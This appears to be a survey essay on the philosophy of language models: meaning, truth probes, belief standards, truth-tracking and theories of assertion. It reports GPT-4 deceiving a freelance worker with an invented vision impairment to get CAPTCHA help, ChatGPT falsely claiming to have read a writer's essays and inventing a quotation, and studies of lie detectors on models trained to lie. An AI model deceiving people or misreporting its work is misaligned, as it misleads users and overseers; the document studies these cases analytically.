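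These context-dependent activations also cause the model's outputs. A model produces the word "bat" because of activations it has computed from all the preceding text, and these will differ between a conversation about cricket and one about caves. The objection about Muhammad fails for the same reason, since the activations can differ between a message about a credit score and an article about boxing.

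Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument still holds. If someone asks a model for a random sentence and it outputs "A bat is stuck in the window", its activations may not favor either kind of bat, and then perhaps nothing determines which one the sentence is about. They are also right that anyone could interpret a set of vectors in infinitely many ways, so the fact that a model has different states for the two kinds of bat doesn't show that one of those states is about animals. But externalists need the model's states only to select a word, because the word's history connects it with animals. The word "Madrid" in an answer to a question about Spain is an easy case, because the question makes clear which Madrid is relevant.

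Hattiangadi and Schoubye have other reasons for denying that a model has implicit beliefs about meaning. One is that its tokens are often fragments of words, so the input doesn't mark which units are meaningful. Stone and Stojnić reply that people also have to infer where words begin and end in speech, since "I want a racket" can sound like "I wanna rack it". Another reason is that the same type of network can be trained on proteins or brain scans, and nothing marks its vectors as encoding language. But nerve cells also work in much the same way whether they serve hearing or balance, and people still understand speech.

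### Whether a chatbot intends to communicate

Whether chatbots have the intentions that meaning supposedly requires depends on how demanding those intentions are. Paul Grice's communicative intentions are very demanding. A speaker must intend to affect her audience's state of mind, partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have such intentions, because the reward scores used in training don't consistently favor conveying a particular proposition and don't depend on whether the current user recognizes an intention.

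A chatbot's behavior can nevertheless look intentional. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a safety test in which GPT-4 messaged a freelance worker for help solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to keep out automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The model wrote, in reasoning the worker couldn't see, that it should make up an excuse. It then replied that it had a vision impairment. This looks like a plan to make somebody believe something, but it is limited evidence of intention because a person had set the goal and asked for the written reasoning in a prompt.

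Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model can infer what the writer of a text was trying to communicate, and that this can influence its next words much as the writer's own intentions would. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, trained a probe on the activations of six models to detect whether a user who shares something wants recognition or an evaluation. The probe worked on all six, although three of the models often failed to respond accordingly. But a system can represent a user's intention without having any intentions of its own, just as a reader can work out what a novelist wanted to convey without wanting to convey it.

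Hattiangadi and Schoubye require less than Grice does, only an implicit intention, which they describe as a connection between an internal representation and behavior. A model has something with this structure if its activations distinguish the two kinds of bat and affect which words it produces. They would reply that these activations represent only which tokens tend to occur together, whereas Sita's concept represents an animal. Their claim that models lack the right intentions therefore depends on a theory of what internal states represent. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that training for accuracy can give a model's states content about the world, some chatbots may come close to meeting Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard.

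### A fabricated quotation

Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to mention to a literary agent, and gave it links to them. It praised the essays without having retrieved them. When she asked whether it was actually reading them, it answered that it was reading every word, and quoted a phrase about Instagram that it attributed to her. She replied that she had not written the lines it quoted.

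It is natural to call ChatGPT's answer false, but this assumes that the answer means something, here that a certain phrase appears in a certain essay, because a meaningless string of characters cannot be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe chatbots' fabrications as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation". They have to say that only the interpretation is false, and that Guinzburg supplied it by treating the output as if an English speaker had written it. This position is consistent and can explain how users are misled. It resembles fictionalism about chatbots, the view that people only pretend that chatbots say things. But it describes the error strangely, since the invented phrase and its attribution to Guinzburg were in the output before she interpreted anything.

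Stone and Stojnić can say that the sentence is false. The word "them" in ChatGPT's answer refers to Guinzburg's essays because the conversation had made them prominent, even though the model never retrieved them. But they also hold that a sentence can have its ordinary meaning without anyone's intentions, so the fact that this one is false doesn't show that ChatGPT meant it or claimed anything by it.

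## Whether a model has beliefs that track the truth

A phrasebook can contain the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" without believing it. To say whether a language model is different, researchers need an account of what beliefs are and a way to detect them. They also need to know whether any beliefs the model has track the truth, since a belief can be true by luck.

### Three accounts of belief

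Representationalists hold that someone who believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain has an internal state with that content and relies on it when she reasons and acts. The evidence that a model believes this would be a pattern of activations that carries the information and affects the output in the right ways.

Dispositionalists think that a belief is a pattern in what someone tends to do, say and feel. A woman believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain if she says so when asked, goes there to visit the Spanish parliament, and is surprised by a map that marks Seville as the capital. On this view, it doesn't matter which internal state produces these tendencies. For a chatbot, the evidence would be that it gives the same answer when the question is reworded, and that the answer fits what it does in other tasks, such as planning a trip or writing code that lists capitals. This account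 allows for borderline cases, such as a model that answers correctly for most wordings of the question but not all. A dispositionalist who thinks feelings are essential will say that a chatbot has at most part of the pattern.

Interpretationists such as Davidson and Dennett hold that a creature has a belief if the best overall interpretation of its behavior includes that belief. On this view, whether a language model has a belief would depend on its behavior as a whole, so a single answer would be weak evidence.

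Researchers can pay people in a way that rewards them for reporting their beliefs honestly. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a scheme in which someone states a probability x for a claim and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A woman who is 80% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia can expect an average of 84 cents if she states 0.8, and 80 cents if she pretends to be certain. A language model can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about it. Developers could use the same formula as a reward in training, but the training would change the model they wanted to measure.

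According to Millière and Buckner, Keeling and Street find all three usual measures of a model's confidence unreliable. If researchers ask the model for a number, it generates the number by the same partly random process as any other text. If they repeat a question and count the answers, the count depends on settings that control the randomness. The third measure is the probability the model gives to "Madrid" after "The capital of Spain is", but this is only the probability that the word comes next. It would be lower if many writers continued with "a lively city", even if none of them doubted that Madrid was the capital.

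Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking inside the model, although they accept that many accounts of belief don't require any particular internal state. They recommend this partly because models did little except produce text, which is less true of chatbots that run code and use other tools. Internal evidence could still help when a chatbot plays a character, because its words may then be a poor guide to what it believes.

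### How a truth probe works

Researchers usually build a truth probe in four steps:

1. They collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Seville is the capital of Spain".
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, often for the last token. This gives a vector h for each statement.
3. They adjust the weights w and b of a simple classifier until it gives true statements a high score p and false ones a low score: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).
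4. They test the classifier on statements they did not use in step 3, ideally about other subjects.

The expression w·h means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. Suppose each vector has two numbers, with w = (1, −1) and b = 0. A statement with activations h = (2, 1) would score 0.73, and one with h = (1, 2) would score 0.27. Researchers call w a truth direction because moving the activations along it raises the score.

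The probe has no access to the text, so if it sorts new statements correctly, the activations must contain something that separates the true ones from the false ones. But the labels in step 1 record what is true, which may differ from what the model believes. If a probe gives "Canberra is the capital of Australia" a low score, either the model has a false belief about Australia's capital or the probe has failed to measure what the model believes.

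In *The internal state of an LLM knows when it's lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on labeled statements and reported high accuracy. Marks and Tegmark used a simpler method the same year. They averaged the activations for true and false statements separately and took the difference as the truth direction.

### Finding a truth direction without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues had already proposed a method that needs no labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be. Burns and colleagues thought that few other features in a model would be consistent in this way, so they searched for a direction that was. They paired each question with the answers "Yes" and "No" to get two opposite statements, x and not-x, and trained a probe to minimize this loss, averaged over all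 the pairs:

[p(x) − (1 − p(not-x))]² + min(p(x), p(not-x))²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that avoids committing itself. Suppose that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" scores 0.9 and its negation scores 0.2:

- First term: (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01
- Second term: 0.2² = 0.04
- Loss: 0.05

If both statements scored 0.5, the first term would be zero but the total loss would be 0.25. If the scores were swapped, with 0.2 for the statement and 0.9 for its negation, the loss would again be 0.05, so you can't tell from the loss which end of the direction is truth.

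A probe could also reach a loss of zero by giving 1 to every text that ends in "Yes" and 0 to every text that ends in "No". Burns and colleagues removed this difference from the activations before training. But as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, the next most prominent difference might not be the model's knowledge either. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property that exactly one statement in each pair has. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples of such properties include being believed by most Westerners, and being both true and easy to verify.

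### The trouble with "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's method and that of Burns and colleagues. They used LLaMA 30b, according to their summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Azaria and Mitchell's statements had included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none contained "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements to a set of common facts, the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Guessing would score about 50%. The probes did this badly even after some training on other negated sentences. The method of Burns and colleagues also failed on negations, although it was designed around them.

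A later experiment suggests that the trouble lies in layers 4 to 10 of the network. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures probes by their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they almost always scored false statements higher than true ones.

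We would expect this result if the early layers represented only the association between "Madrid" and "capital of Spain". "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" contains the same words, so it would get a high score although it is false. In the middle layers, probes trained on affirmative facts also worked well on negated ones, so the network seemed to have processed "not" by then. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negations depends more on the model than on the type of probe, and sets out a test on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Levinstein and Herrmann's result is therefore a warning about how to test probes, and doesn't show that every probe must fail on negations.

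### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed that an internal state is more like a belief the better it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

**Accuracy.** The state should usually be right about things the model can be expected to know. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a stranger who speaks an unknown language. The interpreter starts by assuming that the stranger is right about whether it is raining, but makes no such assumption about monetary policy. Truth probes do well on this standard, at least for simple facts. But a probe that can only choose between "true" and "false" has no good answer for "There is an even number of stars in the Milky Way", because a model could hardly have a reasonable belief about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) criticizes the assumptions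 behind existing probes and proposes one that sorts statements into more than two classes.

**Coherence.** If a probe finds that a model believes Paris is in France and believes Proust was French, it should also find that the model believes the two claims joined by "and". It should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". The evidence is mixed. Probes can handle negation in the middle layers, and Marks and Tegmark found that probes for more complex sentences work better in later layers, perhaps because the model evaluates the parts first. But Faghih and colleagues found that models' answers still often change with the wording. Researchers have not yet shown, across many kinds of rewording, that models' internal states are more coherent than their answers.

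**Uniformity** means that the same probe should work on cities, numbers and job applicants. The evidence is weakest for this requirement. Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions even for affirmative and negated statements about cities. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compares probes for several sets of questions, some on general knowledge and some about a supplied passage, in three small models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B). The directions differed between tasks, and the more similar two probes were, the better each did on the other's task, with a correlation of 0.59. The paper concludes that the difference in direction causes probes to do worse on other tasks, but that correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation and doesn't establish a cause.

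Poor uniformity makes it hard to measure a model's beliefs but doesn't show that it has none. A model might represent truth differently for geography and arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, and say they include uniformity as a standard because researchers want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answer.

The model should **use** the state to decide what to output. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shift the activations for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the state they changed.

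Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true or false, altered the activations along the truth direction, and measured the change in the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". They reported that such changes could make a model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. This is evidence that the models use the truth direction, but only in a task that explicitly asks about truth. In other tasks it is harder to say what effect the change should have, since someone who wants to deceive also does better with true beliefs, but says different things as a result.

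In the Conference on Philosophy of AI's *Book of Abstracts* (2025), Curtis-Trudel and Lennon conclude that neither probes nor interventions have found the kind of representation that a representationalist needs. If they mean a single state that meets all four standards, the evidence supports them. But for simple facts, some states in language models meet two of the standards, accuracy and use, and a phrasebook has no such states.

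### True, commonly said or likely to be approved

Researchers can train probes only on claims that are settled. Such claims are mostly also common in print, accepted by scientists and likely to please a human rater, so a probe may detect one of these properties instead of truth. To tell them apart, researchers need statements for which they differ:

| Statement | True? | Commonly said? |
|---|---|---|
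| Madrid is the capital of Spain | Yes | Yes |
| People use only 10% of their brains | No | Yes |
| Ngerulmud is the capital of Palau | Yes | No |
| Windhoek is the capital of Palau | No | No |

A probe trained only on statements like those in the first and last rows could be detecting either truth or what people commonly say. A probe that detects truth should score the Ngerulmud statement high and the one about brains low, while one that detects what people commonly say should do the reverse.

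To test whether a probe detects approval, researchers could keep the statement the same and change what the user wants to hear, much as Shapira and colleagues did in their work on sycophancy. If the probe's score for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" rises when the user claims to believe it, either the probe is at least partly detecting likely approval or the model has adopted the user's belief. Researchers could check the second possibility by having the model use the information later in a task where the user's opinion no longer matters.

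The same difficulty affects the statement about brains. If a model has picked up the myth from its training text, a good probe of its beliefs should give the myth a high score. So researchers also need independent evidence of what the model believes.

Role-play is a hard case for probes meant to detect a model's beliefs. An actor who plays a conspiracy theorist keeps his own beliefs, so such a probe should presumably ignore the character's. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts. Many of the probes failed, particularly when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given under the same character prompt, which they could not do just by detecting the prompt. The probes that failed may follow the character's beliefs or some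 other property that usually goes with truth. Alternatively, the model may have no beliefs apart from those of the character it is playing, in which case it is not like an actor.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried to get independent evidence of what models believe by studying 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. He checked their hidden beliefs in the reasoning they wrote before answering, and confirmed that the beliefs carried over to other tasks. He then tested four lie detection methods: two probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a judge that read the written reasoning. On 31 open models prompted, rather than trained, to lie, all four methods worked better the more capable the model was. On the 13 trained models, the probes and the classifier did much worse. The judge's average accuracy across lies and honest answers was 0.82, partly because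 Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

Asking a model whether its own statements are truthful is a strong alternative to using a probe. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that this method reached an AUROC of 0.82, even though the test included lies that developers had trained the models to tell. Its best method, which asked a version of the model trained to be more honest, reached 0.88. These results should interest dispositionalists, who count what a model says about its own statements as part of the evidence for what it believes.

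### Mácha on missing propositions

In *Language Without Propositions* (2026), Mácha argues that current models have no internal representation of propositions as things that can be true or false. He thinks this is the main reason they invent facts. By a proposition he means here a unit inside the system, which must meet three conditions:

- It has a definite truth value or probability.
- It can be found and changed without changing other units.
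- Training or design links it to a fact that someone could verify, or to a substitute such as a checked database.

Mácha thinks that models represent words instead. Even if a model connected each word with the right thing, it could still combine "Seville", "capital" and "Spain" into a false sentence. He treats the reliability of the training text as a separate problem. A model trained only on truths might still be unable to represent them properly.

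His main evidence comes from attempts to correct single facts inside a model. De Cao and colleagues changed a model that gave the capital of Namibia as "Namibia" so that it answered "Windhoek". Afterwards, the model was less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. If each fact had its own unit, correcting one should not have affected the other.

This shows that the model stores facts in overlapping ways, but it could still represent each of them. Similarly, changing one byte of a compressed archive can damage several documents, even though the archive contained them all. Mácha grants that models represent simple propositions in a form spread over many vectors, and that probing studies have found directions associated with truth. So his thesis is most plausible as a claim that models have no separate, editable unit for each fact. Editing has side effects and truth directions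 are not very uniform, which both support that claim. But it wouldn't follow that models lack beliefs, since people have beliefs and nobody can edit a single one in a human brain either.

If Mácha means that truth and falsity make no difference inside a model, the probes that separate true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, are evidence against him, as are Marks and Tegmark's interventions. Next-token training sets the weights in every layer, and later training only adjusts them, so Mácha is also wrong that developers create the relevant middle layers after the main training.

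Mácha suggests giving each simple proposition its own vector, independent of all the others. He takes the idea from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* and calls it speculative. Wittgenstein stopped treating simple propositions as independent when he noticed that even very simple ones can exclude one another. For example, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" normally rules out "Seville is the capital of Spain", so a system that stored them independently would need another mechanism to prevent it from accepting both.

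Mácha also argues against David Chalmers, who thinks researchers can interpret AI systems much as Davidson proposed interpreting people. Davidson held that an interpreter must find most of a speaker's beliefs true by her own standards, or she has no reason to attribute beliefs at all. Mácha thinks models invent too much to pass this test. But Davidson needed agreement mainly on obvious matters, and in the tests by Suzgun, Zou and colleagues, newer models correctly judged the great majority of both true and false statements. Chalmers points out that people also give many wrong answers. Mácha replies that people make mistakes within a system of beliefs that they can use to justify their claims, while a model produces truths and falsehoods by the same process. However, a chatbot's ability to correct its mistakes depends partly on what its developers have connected it to.

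### Inherited and live correction

Robert Nozick held, roughly, that a person's belief tracks the truth only if the person would not hold it if it were false. By this standard, a model with fixed weights and no search tool would stop tracking the truth about Spain's capital if the capital moved, even if its belief had been true until then.

Reynolds uses a looser notion of truth-tracking, which comes in degrees and depends on how errors are discovered. For example, a laboratory instrument might produce the figure in the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." The instrument's log, a check against a standard sample or later tests could then reveal a mistake. A text-only model might produce the same sentence because figures like 3.2 are common in laboratory reports. The sentence has the same truth condition in both cases and could be true in both, but in the second case the lead in the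 sample had no influence on the figure.

A model trained on text can still benefit from corrections that people made in the past. If chemists found an error in a published value and later books gave the right one, a model trained on those books will tend to repeat the right value. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. It requires that people made the corrections to get closer to the facts, and that the effects of those corrections survived training. A model trained on propaganda doesn't get this benefit if the revisions served the party line, even if there were many of them. Training against a program that checks results can strengthen derivative answerability, but the checker no longer corrects the model's answers after training ends.

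Live answerability requires that new discrepancies between a model's claims and the facts can currently affect its output. Different tools make this possible in different ways. A search might find the laboratory's record of the sample, and running code could reveal a mistake in converting grams to milligrams. If the record itself is wrong, someone has to measure the sample again.

Having a route isn't enough for what Reynolds calls corrective control, the capacity to detect and repair new errors. In the case of the lead sample, this has five requirements:

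1. Differences in the amount of lead can affect what reaches the system.
2. The system can register that its figure conflicts with some standard.
3. The check doesn't just repeat the error that produced the figure.
4. The conflict is specific enough to guide a response.
5. The system can then improve the figure in time.

All five requirements have to work together. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly raises an alarm whenever the readings drift, but everyone ignores the alarm. This setup meets the first four requirements but not the last. A chatbot that runs a search and then disregards the results would have the same fault.

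Corrective control may also be limited to a single conversation. If a user shows a chatbot that its figure is wrong, it may give the right one for the rest of the conversation. But the model's weights stay the same, so the next user may get the old figure unless the system has saved the correction for later conversations.

### Tests of Reynolds's proposal

Reynolds's distinctions would be most useful if researchers could use them to predict which tool fixes which kind of error. His main proposed experiment uses two sets of medical questions. The answers to the first set are recommendations found in published guidelines or hospital records, while answering the second requires a current measurement or observation of a patient. Researchers would give a chatbot a search tool, a measuring tool or both. Reynolds predicts that search will mainly help with the first set and measurement with the second.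 If search alone helped equally with both, that would count against his distinction between routes.

Another experiment would compare two programs that check a chatbot's answers, one developed from the same model as the chatbot and one trained separately. Suppose the chatbot gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and each checker judges 900 of the 1,000 correctly. If the related checker shares the chatbot's errors, it might catch only 20 of the wrong answers, while the separate checker catches 80. But since each checker makes 100 errors in total, the separate one would also reject 80 correct answers, compared with 20 for the related one. Reynolds therefore wants researchers to count harmful corrections as well as successful ones. A further test would give one system a saved copy of a source and another live access to it, then update the source. Only the system with live access should change its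 answers.

Even if the medical experiment came out as predicted, a simpler explanation would be that tools help when they supply the information a question needs. Reynolds accepts this and proposes a harder test. Researchers would specify in advance both his model and a rival based only on available information, then see which better predicts the results of new combinations of tools and tasks. If the rival does as well, his distinctions add nothing to the prediction.

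He has not yet run any of these tests on real systems. He has tried the comparison on simulated data, but this can't support the proposal because he chose the process that generated the data. In one simulation he made the system's ability to act on corrections affect the results and left it out of the rival model, so his own model was bound to do better.

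## What philosophers take assertion to be

Someone can know that Madrid is the capital of Spain without telling anyone. Asserting it requires doing something, and philosophers disagree about what. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2017) lists six answers. One is that assertion isn't a single interesting kind of act. Four others explain assertion through the speaker's beliefs and intentions, its effect on a conversation, a rule that applies to it, or the responsibility it gives the speaker.

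### Content and force

The clerk can use the same proposition in several ways. She asserts it when she tells a visitor that Madrid is the capital of Spain. She asks about it in "Is Madrid the capital of Spain?", supposes it in "If Madrid is the capital of Spain, the embassies are there", and recites it when she practices her English pronunciation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* explains that Gottlob Frege separated what a sentence says, its content, from the force with which someone utters it. The clerk doesn't assert that Madrid is the capital when she utters the conditional, because it leaves that open. But its first half must have the same content as her assertion to the visitor, or nobody could conclude from the two that the embassies are in Madrid.

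Grammar doesn't determine an utterance's force, such as whether it is an assertion or a question. An actor on stage can utter a declarative sentence without asserting it, and a man who looks at a passing car and says "Very fast" asserts something without using a full sentence. Davidson argued that a special sign for assertion wouldn't solve this problem, because actors and jokers would use it too.

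J. L. Austin distinguished three acts a speaker can perform with one utterance. Suppose a man tells a skater, "The ice over there is very thin." His locutionary act is uttering those words with their meaning. His illocutionary act is what he does in uttering them, which is to warn her. Frightening her off the ice would be a perlocutionary act, which depends on how she reacts. Asserting is an illocutionary act, so someone can assert something without convincing anyone. Austin thought the hearer must at least understand. This seems right for telling, since Bill can't tell Lisa that the station is closed if she has already left the room. But if he says it thinking she is still there, he has arguably asserted it.

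### Expressing a belief to an audience

Assertions seem to express beliefs, but people also assert things they don't believe. Paul Grice's work on meaning suggests a definition that covers both cases. A speaker asserts that p if there is a hearer such that she intends:

1. her utterance to make the hearer believe that p;
2. the hearer to recognize this intention;
3. the hearer to believe that p at least partly because of it.

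The third condition distinguishes a clerk telling a visitor that Madrid is the capital of Spain from the clerk showing him an atlas, because the atlas would convince the visitor whatever the clerk intended.

These conditions are too strict because they exclude a suspect who asserts "I was at home" to detectives he has no hope of convincing. On Kent Bach and Robert Harnish's weaker definition, a speaker asserts that p if she expresses the belief that p and the intention that the hearer believe it too. She expresses an attitude if she intends the hearer, by recognizing this very intention, to take her utterance as a reason to think she has that attitude. The suspect can meet this definition because he may still hope to give the detectives some reason, even a weak one, to think he has the belief and the intention.

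Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson object that an intention to have that same intention recognized would have endlessly long content, which no human mind could grasp. The definition also requires speakers to think about what others will think of their thoughts. Bernard Williams avoided this for honest speakers by treating a sincere assertion as the direct expression of a belief.

### Adding to the common ground

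Robert Stalnaker described how assertions change a conversation's common ground, which is what the participants take for granted for the purposes of the conversation. He represented the common ground as the set of possible worlds, or ways things might be, in which everything they take for granted is true. When the participants accept an assertion, they remove the worlds in which it is false from this set.

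Suppose Ana and Ben don't know whether a museum is open or whether its café is open. That leaves four possibilities. Ana finds out that the museum is open and tells Ben, who accepts this, so two possibilities remain. Repeating it would rule out neither of them, and saying that the museum was shut would rule out both. Stalnaker therefore proposed the rule that an assertion should be true in some of the remaining possibilities but not in all of them.

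Stalnaker's model clearly describes how conversations build on what people have already said, but it does not define assertion, because saying "Suppose the museum is open" removes the same two worlds as asserting that it is open. Stalnaker acknowledged this, since participants only have to accept the common ground for the sake of the conversation, not believe it.

### Rules for asserting

Timothy Williamson proposed in 1996 that a single rule makes assertion what it is, much as the rules of chess make chess what it is:

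One must: assert p only if one knows p.

In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* quotes, he compares asserting something without knowing it to giving a command without the authority to do so. An assertion that breaks the rule is still an assertion, because what matters is that the rule applies to it. Other philosophers accept the general idea but prefer a different rule:

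- Belief norm: assert p only if you believe p.
- Justification norm: assert p only if you have good enough grounds for believing p.

Williamson's best evidence for the knowledge norm, the rule that one should assert only what one knows, comes from lotteries. Ben has one of a million tickets in a fair draw that has already taken place, and nobody has heard the result. Ana can be 99.9999% sure that his ticket lost, but it seems wrong for her to tell him, "Your ticket did not win." It would still seem wrong if the lottery had more tickets. The knowledge norm explains this, because she doesn't know that he lost. Williamson also points out that people challenge assertions by asking "How do you know?" This is weaker evidence, since they also ask "Are you sure?", and by the same reasoning speakers would have to be certain of what they assert.

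The knowledge norm seems too strict in other cases. A woman reads 4:35 on a café clock and tells a friend the time. It is 4:35, but the clock stopped days ago, so she doesn't know it. A man says he has a cat at home, unaware that burglars have just taken it. Neither seems to have spoken improperly. Williamson replies that such speakers break the rule but act reasonably, like a driver who breaks the speed limit because of a faulty speedometer. The reply is plausible, but it makes the norm hard to test, because its defenders can treat any intuition against it as a judgment about blame.

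Experiments haven't settled whether assertions have to be true. John Turri asked people about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex among her watches. Most said she should not tell a guest she has one, which suggests that assertions have to be true. But in the story Maria knew that the inventory was sometimes wrong. Reuter and Brössel removed this detail and asked whether her assertion was permissible, and most answers then fitted a norm that requires justification rather than truth. Kneer got similar results with other stories. Marsili and Wiegmann found that Turri's participants had taken "should" to mean what would serve Maria's aims, not what a rule required. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the latest studies support norms that permit some false assertions.

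Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, argues against the knowledge norm with cases in which the speaker doesn't believe what she says. Stella, a fourth-grade teacher, believes in creationism on faith. But she recognizes that the evidence overwhelmingly supports evolution, and thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so on the usual view she doesn't know it, but she seems to have done nothing wrong as a speaker. Lackey concludes that people may assert what it is reasonable for them to believe, whether or not they believe it.

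Ernest Sosa defends the knowledge norm by saying that someone like Stella is a mouthpiece for an institution. Willard-Kyle replies in *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion* by changing another of Lackey's examples. In the original, a grieving pediatrician has come to doubt that vaccines are safe but correctly tells parents that vaccines have no connection with autism. Willard-Kyle imagines that the same man isn't a doctor but has studied the research and says this to strangers in the street. He represents no institution, and he still seems to speak properly. Willard-Kyle's own norm allows people to assert what they are in a position to know, which is roughly knowledge without the requirement of belief.

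In *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, Tebben keeps Williamson's norm and argues that knowledge requires commitment to a proposition, not belief in it. On this view, Stella would know that humans evolved from *Homo erectus* while believing that they did not, which is hard to accept.

### Taking responsibility for a claim

C. S. Peirce thought asserting something was like taking an oath, because it exposes the speaker to penalties if what she says is false. Robert Brandom emphasizes that the speaker has to defend her claim against legitimate challenges, and that her hearers may claim whatever follows from it. John MacFarlane adds that she can pass a challenge on to someone whose word she relied on, and that she must withdraw the claim if it turns out to be untrue.

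Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, points out that these philosophers describe two different responsibilities. One is accountability, meaning that others may criticize the speaker if the claim is false. The other is the responsibility to show that the claim is true when someone legitimately asks. Assertion involves both, but each can occur without the other. For example, a man at an office dinner says of two absent colleagues, "I bet they're in bed together", although he knows why each of them is really away. People can blame him for the falsehood, but if they ask how he knows, he can say that he was only guessing. A debater in a competition, by contrast, has to defend the motion, but nobody blames her if it is false.

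Even both together aren't enough, as Peter Pagin argued. Consider "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed." Someone who says this accepts the responsibilities, but doesn't seem to have claimed that Socrates never existed. She could add "and he did exist" without contradicting herself. Marsili therefore requires the speaker to present the proposition as true. On his definition, a speaker asserts that p if and only if:

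1. she utters an expression whose content is p;
2. she thereby presents p as true;
3. she thereby takes on both responsibilities for p.

The first condition excludes what a speaker only implies. If someone asks where John is spending the summer and Ana answers "Somewhere in Canada", she implies that she doesn't know exactly where, but she doesn't assert it.

### Seven cases

Consider seven speakers, or apparent speakers. An actor on stage says "The king is dead." A café's parrot squawks "The kitchen is closed." A recording at a station announces that the next train leaves at nine. A spokesperson reads out "The company knew nothing about the leak." An unsigned note on a club's noticeboard says "The treasurer is stealing." A two-year-old says "Doggy gone." The last is Stella. The table shows whether each case is an assertion on the four kinds of account:

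| Case | Communicative intention | Common ground | Norm | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's line | No | Only within the play | No | No |
| Parrot | No | No | No | No |
| Recorded announcement | Yes, by the railway's staff | Yes, by the railway | Yes, by the railway | Yes, by the railway |
| Spokesperson | Yes, by the company, if its managers' intentions count as its own | Yes, by the company | Yes, by the company | Yes, by the company |
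| Anonymous note | Yes | Yes, if its readers count as taking part in a conversation | Yes | Yes, though hard to enforce |
| Small child | Not on Grice's or Bach and Harnish's definition | Perhaps | Doubtful | In part at most |
| Stella | Yes on Grice's definition, doubtful on Bach and Harnish's | Yes | Yes, and proper on Lackey's norm but not on the belief norm or, usually, the knowledge norm | Yes |

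The norm theorist gets the right answer about the actor only by assuming that the rule doesn't apply to him. Explaining this by saying that he isn't asserting anything would be circular, so the theorist needs a separate account of when a speaker falls under the rule. That account will probably mention intentions or responsibilities.

Nobody thinks a parrot that utters a sentence asserts anything. It is less clear whether a person does when he accidentally produces a meaningful sentence in a language he doesn't know. Marsili suggests that anyone who wants to exclude this case can require speakers to take on their commitments knowingly and intentionally. He leaves the question open because some philosophers accept unintentional assertions.

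The loudspeaker at the station has no intentions, but the staff who installed the recording do. If they forget to switch the recording off when the timetable changes, they no longer intend anyone to believe that a train leaves at nine. A theorist who explains assertion by intentions then has to appeal to what the staff intended when they made the recording. A commitment theorist can say more simply that the railway is still accountable for the announcement.

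The spokesperson makes a proxy assertion, which is an assertion by one party through another. Tebben gives the similar example of a man who writes an advertisement saying that a toothpaste freshens your breath. The company, not the writer, has made that claim. If the spokesperson privately doubts her statement, she may be doing something wrong, but the company has to defend or withdraw it.

Pagin cites anonymous assertions as a problem for commitment theorists, because someone who makes one seems to take on hardly any commitments. Marsili answers that if the members of a club received an anonymous note, they would be entitled to blame the writer if they found out who it was. A writer who knows that nobody will find out has less reason to be careful, which explains why people trust such notes less.

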